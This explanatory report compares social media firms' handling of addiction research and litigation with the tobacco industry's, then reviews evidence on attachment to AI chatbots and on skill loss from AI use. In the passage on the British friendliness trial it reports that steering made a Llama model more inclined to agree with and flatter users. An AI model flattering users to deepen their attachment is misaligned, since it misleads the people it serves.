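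TikTok's estimate was about habit, and the state inferred addiction from it. Few people watch 260 of the shortest videos in a row, and those who do probably liked the app from the start. A company could get such a number by checking when new users tend to stay, without measuring whether anyone wanted to stop.

TikTok's test of a time limit for teenagers is more informative. It found that a 60-minute prompt cut average daily use from 108.5 minutes to 107. According to Kentucky, TikTok judged the tool partly by whether media coverage of it improved public trust. The company replied that the state had chosen misleading quotations and taken outdated documents out of context.

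*'We're basically pushers'*, published by The Markup in January 2026, reports that employees of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, called Instagram a drug and themselves "pushers" in internal messages. One employee worried that people were binging so much that they could no longer feel reward. Meta similarly complained that the allegations relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to a POLITICO report on the same court filing, also titled *'We're basically pushers'* (Katzenberger, 2025).

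Meta's objection has some merit here. The employees were expressing an opinion in a chat, whereas Claude Teague of R.J. Reynolds was proposing what his company should make. Executives' goals are better evidence of company policy than employees' chats. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a group that campaigns against large technology companies, quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as wanting the company's top goal for 2017 to be teenagers' time on its products. A 2024 document called new teenage users "mission critical" to Instagram.

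Another Instagram presentation described teenagers as a way to recruit their parents, siblings and grandparents, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Meta Outlines Economics of Addiction Business Model* (2026). This closely parallels R.J. Reynolds' interest in 14-to-24-year-olds as the market of the future. The presentation doesn't show that Meta set out to "addict" families, which is the campaigners' word, since most companies that sell to young people hope to keep them as customers.

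The tobacco industry's argument over the word "addiction" has also returned in social media litigation. At a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, distinguished clinical addiction from "problematic use", a phrase that The Tech Oversight Project (2026) called a "liability shield". He had a better case than the tobacco executives did in 1994, because psychiatry's main diagnostic manual has no entry for social media addiction. But even without a recognized diagnosis, people can keep scrolling when they want to stop.

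In November 2025 Reuters reported on a court filing that described Project Mercury, a 2020 Meta study in which people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the work and later said the method was flawed because the people who felt better were those who already believed Facebook was bad for them. If the result was right, it was evidence that Facebook did some harm, but also evidence against large withdrawal effects, because the average participant felt better within days.

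### How Meta planned to influence research

Meta's lawyers had a large role in what the company studied and recorded. At a federal trial in August 2026, states revealed that in-house lawyers had removed data from a teen-safety presentation to reduce Mosseri's "litigation exposure risk" (Law360's *'News To Me'*). Mosseri said he had not known. A senior Meta analyst told a jury in Tennessee that the company should keep its user research private because outsiders would misinterpret it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). Publishing the whole study would address that concern better than secrecy does, though the concern is fair when a single slide leaks.

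Like the tobacco companies, Meta claimed attorney-client privilege over many documents. In September 2026 a federal judge in California ordered it to review its claims on 300 of them again. Plaintiffs' lawyers had complained of a culture of abusing the privilege, citing Instagram hats embroidered with "a/c priv", shorthand for a document withheld as privileged (Law360's *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*).

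Newly unredacted Meta documents, made public on 23 October, included notes on Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist whose 2024 book *The Anxious Generation* blames smartphones and social media for a rise in mental illness among teenagers. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that one goal was to "get the academic community to disavow" him. The discussions took place in 2023, according to Qué!'s *Meta planeó una 'estrategia de susurro' contra Jonathan Haidt* (2026), and the speakers worked in Meta's research division. Auerbach's *Meta's Jonathan Haidt 'smear campaign' is Big Tech overreach* (2026) quotes Curtiss Cobb, now a vice president of research, who appears to have asked about academics, "Can't co-opt them, so how do we enrage them?"

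The philosopher of science Cailin O'Connor describes other papers from the same release in *It's now official, tech is the new tobacco* (2026). Researchers complained that lawyers were blocking studies of young people's mental health, and one asked whether legal staff would approve a study limited to positive outcomes. Meta also planned to work with the National Academies of Sciences, which advise the US government, and to "greatly shape the nature of the questions they will explore". If that failed, it would work with another group and make sure nobody evaluated its products' features.

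Meta's papers closely resemble Philip Morris's plan for the Institute of Medicine, and they too do not show whether the company succeeded. Meta's staff hoped that the statistician Andrew Gelman would write a "take-down piece", but he says nobody from the company ever contacted him about Jonathan Haidt (Heer, 2026, *Meta Executives Met to 'Get the Academic Community to Disavow' Jonathan Haidt*). The psychologist Candice Odgers says that Meta does not fund her research and never approached her to influence what she says about social media (Odgers, 2026, *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*).

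Independent critics are now under suspicion because of a plan they knew nothing about. *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (boyd, 2026) describes an earlier version of this problem, in which the pressure came from a politician who favoured restriction. As a graduate student, danah boyd oversaw a review of online dangers to children, and she says that Richard Blumenthal, then Connecticut's attorney general, told her to find different data. A journalist later investigated whether she had falsified results for the technology industry and found that she had not.

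Meta has also sought allies outside universities. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* reports that the company used influencers, including parents, to promote Instagram's accounts for teenagers. One medical influencer said Meta had paid for a post and edited the script. The influencer felt "manipulated" after learning of the child safety lawsuits. Some influencers also called for a law requiring Apple and Google to check users' ages in their app stores, which would move much of the responsibility away from Meta.

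### Ties between researchers and companies

Two preprints examine how much technology companies have influenced research in general. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies can influence research without fraud. A company can keep unwelcome findings private, fund scientists whose interests already suit it, or give data only to researchers whose study designs it approves. It can also direct attention to users' choices and away from the product, as Sackler did with people who misused OxyContin.

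In one of their examples, Meta researchers accepted a 10% significance threshold when reporting a benefit to wellbeing. In a later collaboration with academics, people who left the platform voted for Donald Trump 2.6% less, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for testing many outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.076, and the study treated the result as not significant. The correction was reasonable, since testing many outcomes makes some look significant by chance, but Meta's researchers had applied a looser standard when the finding was good for the company.

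In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues checked 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals for funding, collaboration or employment ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X within the period each journal's disclosure rules cover. They found ties for 49% of papers, but readers could identify a tie from the paper itself in only 20%. Among papers that explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

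Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had company ties, and a tenth of authors accounted for 79% of the years of company support. Among identifiable academic editors, 34% had ties, and no published paper disclosed an editor's tie.

The estimate that about 80% of papers had some tie through an author, editor or reviewer is less certain. Most reviewers are anonymous, so the researchers extrapolated from 82 who had agreed to be named. Those 82 might have more or fewer ties than other reviewers.

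According to O'Connor, academics who work with technology companies have objected that social media is not harmful in the way tobacco is, that their colleagues at Meta are good researchers, and that the preprints are polemical. The first objection affects whether the comparison is fair, but not whether authors should disclose their funding. The second is compatible with the preprints' argument, which does not depend on any scientist being dishonest.

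The second preprint has more serious limits. The researchers count a link to Microsoft, which owns LinkedIn, even if the paper is about another platform. The preprint cannot show whether ties changed any result or whether companies chose scientists who already agreed with them. The researchers have not released their data because it would identify individuals, so outsiders cannot easily check how they classified a paper. They also disclose small ties of their own, including a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018 on which one of them was senior personnel but received no money.

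Bak-Coleman and colleagues found more industry ties than expected in research on why people share misinformation, and fewer in research on how platforms work. About half of the papers on mental health, the subject of most of the lawsuits, had ties, which was about average. The preprint therefore gives no particular reason to think that companies have diverted scientists from studying teenagers' mental health.

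### The verdicts and Meta's settlement

Social media companies had a defence that cigarette makers lacked: Section 230, a 1996 American law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Facebook did not exist until 2004, so dependence on social media was not why Congress passed the law. Plaintiffs eventually got around it by suing over design features such as endless feeds.

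In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman with addictive features and awarded her $6 million. *Social media's 'Big Tobacco' moment will bring more unexpected changes* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the verdict to the tobacco cases. The same week as the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety.

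Meta settled with 52 attorneys general on 26 August, less than ten days into the federal trial. It agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, explain that $12 billion is guaranteed. The other $5 billion or so depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap agreeing to equivalent limits for teenagers and comparable payments.

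Teenagers will get a default limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, according to Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes*. Meta must also restrict night-time access and notifications, hide like counts by default, and offer a chronological feed. Within a year it has to distinguish adults, teenagers and children under 13 with a specified accuracy. Meta can keep infinite scroll, although Fortune (2026) points out that it removes the natural place to stop.

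An independent auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must produce a plan to fix it, but the auditor's recommendations are not otherwise binding. The states apparently have to keep the auditor's reports confidential, so parents may never learn whether the limits work.

| | Tobacco settlement, 1998 | Meta settlement, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
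| Who pays | Several cigarette makers | One company |
| Amount | $206 billion over 25 years, then continuing | $12 billion guaranteed, up to $17.1 billion |
| What changes the payments | Cigarette shipments and inflation | Whether rivals accept similar terms |
| Openness | Companies publish internal documents | Audit reports apparently confidential |
| Admission of wrongdoing | None | None |

The guaranteed sum is about 6% of the original tobacco figure, not adjusted for inflation, and equals roughly three weeks of Meta's 2025 revenue. An equal split among 52 governments would give each about $231 million. Texas collected nearly twice that in tobacco money in 2025. Meta's settlement therefore gives states a much smaller stake in the company's survival than the tobacco settlement gave them in the tobacco companies' survival.

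It also gives states a different incentive. They lose tobacco money when people smoke less, but they would get more from Meta if its rivals also had to limit teenagers' use. Meta would benefit too, because teenagers who reached its daily limit could not simply move to an app without one.

Restrictions are spreading elsewhere. Australia banned social media for under-16s in 2025, and Britain, Canada and others have said they will follow, although a French ban for under-15s was blocked on constitutional grounds in August 2026 (OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026)). Social media's billions of users evidently did not prevent these restrictions. But most of the people losing access are too young to vote, so these laws are a poor test of what would happen if a government tried to restrict adults' access.

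### Where the evidence of harm is weaker than for tobacco

Smokers are about 15 to 30 times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. Research has found no comparably strong link between social media and harm. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their wellbeing. The National Academies' review, which Odgers quotes, also found "small effects and weak associations". This appears to be the review that Meta hoped to influence, but Odgers and others reached similar conclusions separately.

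Social media use could seriously harm some teenagers even if it explains only a small share of the variation in their mood. Smoking also explains only a modest share of the variation in who gets lung cancer, because most smokers never get it. But the evidence on smoking is stronger. Researchers followed smokers for decades and found more disease among those who smoked more and less among those who quit. They also found known carcinogens in the smoke. Studies of social media often have to rely on teenagers' own reports of both their use and their mood. Unhappy teenagers may turn to their phones more, which would produce a correlation even if phones did no harm.

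*Panic First, Evidence Later* (Grimes and Ohakpougwu, 2026) collects further objections to Haidt, including that teenage mental health has not worsened in every country where phones spread. Odgers suggests other causes, such as losing a parent. The number of American children who lost a parent to drug overdose or guns more than doubled between 2011 and 2021, so the opioid epidemic may explain part of what Haidt attributes to social media.

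Experiments avoid some of these problems but have their own. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott et al., 2020) reports that paying Facebook users to leave the platform for four weeks improved their wellbeing slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that short breaks cannot undo harm that builds up over years, and that leaving alone is like being the only non-smoker in a smoky office. Both points are reasonable explanations of why an experiment might miss a large harm, but they don't show that one exists.

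Evidence about particular features can be stronger than evidence about time spent online. Testimony published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026) cites internal documents indicating that Meta recommended children's accounts to adults it had identified as "groomers" at nearly four times the rate for other adults. A regulator would not need to know Instagram's average effect on mood to restrict those recommendations.

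Evidence of compulsive use is also stronger than evidence of lasting illness. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song offered about 2,000 smartphone users either payments to reduce their screen time or a tool to limit it. Those who were paid still used social media less after the payments ended, and many users set limits when given the tool. The economists estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use.

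Another experiment suggests why people who dislike these apps keep using them. Bursztyn and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. On average they wanted $59 if their fellow students stayed, but would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave. For Instagram the figures were $47 and $10. Quitting was hard largely because students would miss what everyone else was doing, so a restriction on all students could be much easier for each of them than quitting alone.

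## How dependent are people on AI in their personal lives?

There is good evidence of attachment to chatbots, much less evidence of compulsive use, and very little on how people fare in the months after losing a chatbot. Researchers have mostly given people a chatbot and followed them for a few weeks, or studied users' reactions when a company changed or withdrew one. Economists have paid people to give up Facebook for a month, but there is little comparable work on chatbots.

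### A trial that varied how friendly the AI was

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, December 2025) describes the most informative experiment so far, which randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions of the same AI. The "relationship-seeking" versions joked, expressed emotion, claimed to have had experiences and showed interest in the user's life, while the "relationship-avoiding" versions were formal and impersonal.

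To make these versions, the researchers used a steering vector, a list of numbers that they add to a language model's internal activity while it processes text. If h is the model's internal state at one layer and v is the steering vector, the altered state is

h + λv.

The researchers trained v on about 16,000 pairs of friendly and impersonal replies, so that adding v made friendly replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. The multiplier λ sets how much of v is added or subtracted. In the trial it ranged from −1 (coldest) to 1 (friendliest), and at 0 the model was unmodified Llama 3.1, made by Meta. A written instruction to be friendly would have been less reliable, because a participant can talk a model out of it. In a separate test, 297 people found the AI steadily friendlier as λ rose, with little loss of coherence.

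Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half were assigned, again at random, to discuss personal and emotional matters, and half to debate British policy. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

At first, participants rated the friendly AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap was 4 points, because the friendly AI had become less engaging and the cold one more so.

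Attachment, by contrast, was higher among users of the friendly AI. Every Friday, participants rated how far they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over, as a measure of separation distress. Users of the friendly AI scored about 6 points higher out of 100. At the end of the month, they also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.83 points higher (95% confidence interval 3.20 to 8.46). This is the difference between the friendly and cold groups after adjusting for their answers at the start, so it doesn't mean that everyone's interest rose by that much. People also may not act on their stated intentions. A single conversation had no detectable effect on intentions a month later.

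Engagement, attachment and the intention to seek companionship all peaked at a moderate level of friendliness, a λ of about 0.5, and were lower at 1, perhaps because an AI that claims to have lived a human life puts people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025. The median model from 2025 matched a λ of 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment.

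### Did wanting rise while liking fell?

Addiction research distinguishes between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. Some drug users come to crave a drug more while enjoying it less. In the trial, users of the friendly AI came to like it less, while their sadness at the end of the week grew. But sadness also grew among users of the cold AI, at roughly half the rate, and the difference in growth was barely statistically significant. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access.

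The researchers also found that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That figure means little by itself, because about a quarter of people would show this pattern if both trends were random noise. Comparing the randomly assigned groups is more useful. For every 23 people who got a friendly AI instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed the pattern. When a friendly AI was combined with emotional conversations, it was about one extra person for every 11.

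Participants could also take extra time to say goodbye to the AI at the end, and 44% did. The participants' odds of saying goodbye were twice those of people who had talked to the AI only once. But the friendly versions as a group did not get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

Using a friendly AI for a month made no detectable difference to participants' emotional or social health. People who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The trial found more attachment but no lasting gain in wellbeing. It did not measure whether losing the AI left people worse off than never having had it, because the main group took its final survey on the last day of access rather than weeks later.

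Another limitation is that the steering vector also made the model more inclined to agree with users and flatter them. Some participants may have grown attached to the agreement more than to the warmth.

### How many people this could affect

Before the trial, 33% of participants, who were broadly representative of British adults, had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year. Only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Most had used ChatGPT or another general assistant, and few had used an app designed for companionship.

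American teenagers report more use. In a 2025 survey of 1,060 teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media, 72% had tried an AI companion and 13% used one every day (cited in De Freitas, 2026, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*). A third had chosen AI over a person for a conversation about something important or serious. However, frequent use alone does not prove dependence.

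In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users in a given week sent messages suggesting heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people.

The estimate relies on software that classifies messages, and because attachment is so rare, even small errors can greatly distort it. If the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000 unattached users, about two-thirds of the people it flagged would not actually be attached. It would also miss attached users who never write about their feelings for the chatbot.

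### Do chatbots make heavy users lonely?

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) describes another four-week trial, run by researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The researchers had 981 adults use ChatGPT in text mode, with a neutral AI voice or with a more expressive one. They also assigned participants to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked.

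People who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it. But they chose how long to talk, so loneliness could have caused the heavy use instead. The conditions that the study assigned had smaller and more mixed effects. For example, people assigned to personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to be less emotionally dependent.

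This seems to conflict with Kirk and colleagues, who found that emotional conversations increased reliance on the AI by nearly 9 points out of 100. One likely reason is that their comparison group debated government policy, which gives people less reason to want another conversation about their problems. Neither trial had a group that spent the same time on something other than AI.

Two longer studies followed users for about a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, and surveyed 439 of them again. Heavy users tended to remain so. They also spent less time with other people in person and had lower wellbeing, though these associations were small. The study measured later chatbot use and time with other people in the same survey, so it cannot show which affected the other.

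Among the 439 people, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. Those who had mainly used it for companionship at the start were no more likely than others to have continued. This is evidence against the idea that companionship alone keeps most users from quitting, but nearly two-thirds of the original sample did not answer the second survey and could have differed from those who did.

The other study, *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026), followed up with 114 adults who had taken part in a five-week experiment in 2024. Some had talked to an assistant about social and emotional matters for at least ten minutes a day, while others had used AI as they normally would. A year later, there was no reliable difference between the groups in loneliness, dependence on AI or problematic use. With only 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the study could easily have missed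 a moderate effect.

Problematic use here means use that a person finds hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their life. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people (6.1%) scored above the midpoint. The true rate could be higher, because the people who dropped out were more impulsive and more likely to have a mental health condition.

Suh and colleagues also found that people who used AI to manage their feelings reported more problematic use. Part of this correlation arises because the scale the researchers adapted counts turning to AI for relief from anxiety or helplessness as a sign of problematic use.

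Asking people to stop using AI tests dependence more directly, but the available study is very small. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked frequent users in South Korea to go without chatbots for four working days. The ten who completed the study, mostly students, often felt frustrated, put off tasks and felt awkward asking other people for help. One compared this to living without a dishwasher or a robot vacuum cleaner, which sounds more like inconvenience than withdrawal. Some also doubted that they could still do certain tasks alone, which may be a sign of deskilling.

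The researchers excluded an eleventh participant for not following the rules, which is unfortunate because people who cannot abstain are the most important to understand in such a study. The study also had no comparison group, and four days is too short to learn whether the discomfort fades.

### When Replika changed its companions

Companies often change or remove chatbots that people are attached to, which lets researchers compare users' posts before and after. An early case was Replika, a companion app with about 2.5 million users. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role-play for all users without announcing it, and companions that used to flirt now changed the subject.

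*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12,793 posts by 3,784 people on Reddit's Replika forums. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60, because people were posting more in general. The share of posts that were negative, a better measure because it adjusts for the extra posting, rose by about 11 percentage points and stayed higher until the data ended nearly a month later. Some users described heartbreak, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companions.

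The same researchers asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing their AI companion, a favourite brand, a pet or a favourite app. On a 100-point scale, users rated how much they would mourn their companion at 64, compared with 47 for the brand and 75 for the pet. But they expected to be no more disappointed by losing the companion than by losing the app. This is evidence that being attached to a companion differs from finding it useful. However, the sample came from Replika's online fan communities, and people do not always predict their own grief accurately.

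### The two removals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025, when it introduced GPT-5, and brought it back for paying users within days, after protests. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X from that week with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described practical dependence on it, such as a business that relied on its writing style. The posts came from only 381 accounts.

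Some users reacted intensely. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a close friend and reported crying all morning. According to De Freitas, however, Reddit posts about the Replika change contained more sadness and stronger signs of loss than posts about GPT-5, which makes sense because many more Replika users thought of their chatbot as a partner.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, which could be several hundred thousand people. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 #keep4o posts by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the retirement and then declined gradually, but had not stopped six weeks later, when the data end.

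Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37% mentioned trust or an emotional relationship, 29% users' rights, and 28% the lack of an equivalent alternative (a post could give two reasons). Few posts were mainly about switching to another model. The protesters could still use ChatGPT, so they were objecting to the loss of one particular model.

We can't tell from these posts how common such feelings were. There was about one protesting account for every 130,000 weekly ChatGPT users, and each account posted about ten times on average. But 381 accounts wrote most of the English posts under the hashtag in the week when OpenAI changed its mind, so a company may respond to a small group of users if they are upset enough. OpenAI may also have considered private complaints and cancelled subscriptions.

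Strong attachment to a chatbot and grief when it changes do not always keep people using it. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a Reddit user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one AI companion in just over a year. After an update made the companion more distant, the user felt rejected and stopped using it altogether.

### Character.AI's limits on minors

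After the suicide of a 14-year-old user and growing legal pressure, Character.AI announced in October 2025 that under-18s would lose access to open-ended chat by late November, a restriction meant to protect them. In the meantime, it limited them to two hours a day. The company put minors at under 10% of its roughly 20 million monthly users, or up to about two million people, though that figure depends on users giving their real ages.

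*"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) found that users who lost AI companions through updates, safety measures or shutdowns reported grief comparable to that of losing a person. This finding doesn't show how many of Character.AI's teenage users felt such grief or how long it lasted.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compiled 30 cases in which a company altered or removed a companion, including Character.AI's limits. For the 19 cases with enough data, it analysed Reddit posts from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it, about seven million posts and comments in all. It used posts from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for wider trends. Signs of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief increased as soon as the changes took effect.

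The average probably overstates the effect of a typical change, because Do and colleagues included only cases that had already provoked a documented negative reaction, except where users lost a companion altogether. The software classified posts, so the results could reflect distressed users posting more, even if no one's mood changed. Two weeks is also too short to distinguish a brief shock from lasting harm.

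The study is more useful for deciding how to introduce a restriction. Companies made half of the 30 changes for safety or regulatory reasons, but in 22 of them the company gave users no practical help with the transition, such as a way to export conversations. Changes without such help tended to have worse immediate effects. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment in which warning people before ending a conversation with an AI reduced their feelings of loss. A regulator could therefore keep a restriction and require companies to give users notice and help with the transition.

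Outages could provide another test, since users cannot prepare for them and they affect happy and unhappy users alike. In November 2025, a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT and many other services. News coverage focused on interrupted work, which is evidence of practical reliance but not of attachment. The effect of losing ChatGPT would also be hard to isolate because so many sites failed at once.

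### Is "addiction" the right word?

Questionnaires about technology addiction borrow their criteria from those used to diagnose substance and behavioural disorders. Suh and colleagues list seven criteria, and the evidence for chatbots varies widely among them.

| Criterion | Evidence for chatbots |
|---|---|
| Preoccupation | Part of the scale on which most of Suh and colleagues' participants scored low |
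| Distress when it is unavailable | Sadness in the British trial and distressed posts after withdrawals, but little evidence on how long individuals' distress lasts |
| Needing more for the same effect | Not shown. Enjoyment fell in the British trial, but participants had short daily sessions and could not choose to use much more |
| Loss of control | Some users report it, but how common it is remains unclear |
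| Harm to work, study or relationships | Heavy users see people less in person, but the cause is unclear |
| Loss of other interests | Not clearly shown |
| Use to escape a low mood | Common, but people also phone a friend for this reason |

Loss of control matters most for compulsive use, but researchers have measured it poorly. Suh and colleagues excluded two items from their problematic use score, feeling anxious without access and failing to cut down, because they overlapped with another questionnaire in the survey. The low scores they found are therefore weak evidence that users can stop when they want to.

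*People Are Not Becoming "AIholic"* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) argues that heavy use of ChatGPT is a disorder only if it comes with impaired control, distress and real damage to someone's life. It rightly notes that a questionnaire designed for drug use can make an enthusiastic user look ill. For example, a student may think about ChatGPT often and use it every day because they have a lot of essays to write.

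Other evidence also doesn't fit addiction well. Kirk and colleagues point out that a larger dose of an addictive drug usually creates more dependence, but their friendliest AI created less attachment than a moderately friendly one. They think it is more likely that chatbots take time away from healthier activities.

These averages could hide a small number of people with a serious problem. A condition that affects one person in 1,000 would appear about twice in a general sample of 2,000, too rarely for a trial to detect, but would affect a million people among a billion users. For now, "attachment" describes the evidence better than "addiction", but tobacco companies showed how easily a dispute over the word "addiction" can distract from whether people can quit.

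AI researchers have done little to settle how dependent people are on AI. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on threats to users' thinking or mental health, compared with more than 2,000 on AI safety in general. Of the 10, two dealt with addiction and none with deskilling.

They searched only titles and abstracts for keywords, so they would have missed papers that used other terms. They also concentrated on technical conferences, but psychologists and human–computer interaction researchers publish much of their work elsewhere. Even so, the gap is very large. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that companies have little financial reason to encourage people to use their products less, and that these harms are harder to identify than a violent or illegal answer because they develop over many conversations.

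## How dependent are workplaces and public bodies on AI?

An employer can depend on AI even if none of its staff feel attached to a chatbot. Suppose an insurer uses AI to summarise claims. Its claims handlers may have lost the ability to write good summaries. Or they may still write them well, but the insurer has cut the team from 20 people to eight, so an outage would leave a backlog. Or the insurer might get through a short outage but need months to adapt its software to another company's model.

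These problems require different measurements. To test individual skill, researchers take the tool away and compare its users with similar people who never had it. For an organisation's routines, the best evidence is how much work gets done during an outage and how soon staff find another way to do it. Reliance on one supplier depends on how much time and money switching would take.

### Do experienced workers lose skills?

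The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software, looking only at procedures that doctors did without it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of these procedures in the three months before the software arrived and in 22.4% in the three months after.

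A fall of six percentage points could mean missed cancers, but it may not reflect a loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects the published objections. The patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas they have, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, although both would be expected to fall if the doctors had become worse at spotting them.

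A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3% of procedures before AI and 27.2% after it, a difference well within chance. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between patients, the trial found no significant change between the first phase and the last.

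The trial included so few doctors that it could have missed a modest loss of skill. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. The less experienced group had also gained well over a year of practice by then, which could have hidden some deskilling.

Pedersen and colleagues point out a difference that might reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients but not others, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Doctors' attention may slip while AI is part of the job and recover after it is removed. If so, doctors at a hospital that lost its AI would perform worse, but only for a short time. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may never have relied on the software, since it had not improved their detection rate.

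### Learners who never acquire the skill

There is stronger evidence that AI can keep people from learning a skill. A student who uses it may end up worse at unaided work than if she had never used it. This differs from deskilling, in which people lose a skill they already have.

In a trial by Bastani and colleagues (2025), high school students who practised mathematics with a standard ChatGPT interface got 48% higher grades during practice than students without AI, but 17% lower grades on a later exam taken without AI access. Yao notes in *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) that students whose AI tutor gave hints also did better in practice, but their exam grades did not drop in the same way.

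Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, got a similar result with programmers. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using an unfamiliar code library. Half could ask an AI assistant for help. They finished the tasks about two minutes sooner than the others, but the difference could have been chance. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the programmers who'd had the assistant averaged 50%, and the others averaged 67%. According to Anthropic's summary, the gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code.

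Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI users' screens and sorted them into six patterns of use. People who handed all the coding to the AI finished fastest, averaging 19.5 minutes, and scored 39% on the quiz. People who had the AI write code and then questioned it until they understood the code averaged 24 minutes and scored 86%. These averages are very uncertain because only 26 people were spread across the six patterns, and stronger programmers may have chosen the patterns that led to higher scores.

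Even 15 minutes of AI help can measurably reduce how well people perform without it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had adults solve fraction problems with or without AI, then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, people who had just lost the AI solved 71%, compared with 77% for those who never had it. An earlier version of the experiment found a wider gap, 57% against 74%, but the way it selected participants probably left weaker ones in the AI group.

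Participants are unlikely to have forgotten how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes. The other group had more practice, and people who lose a tool may not bother to try when nothing depends on their answers. Participants who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, solving 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. But participants chose how to use the AI, so asking for answers may not have caused the difference.

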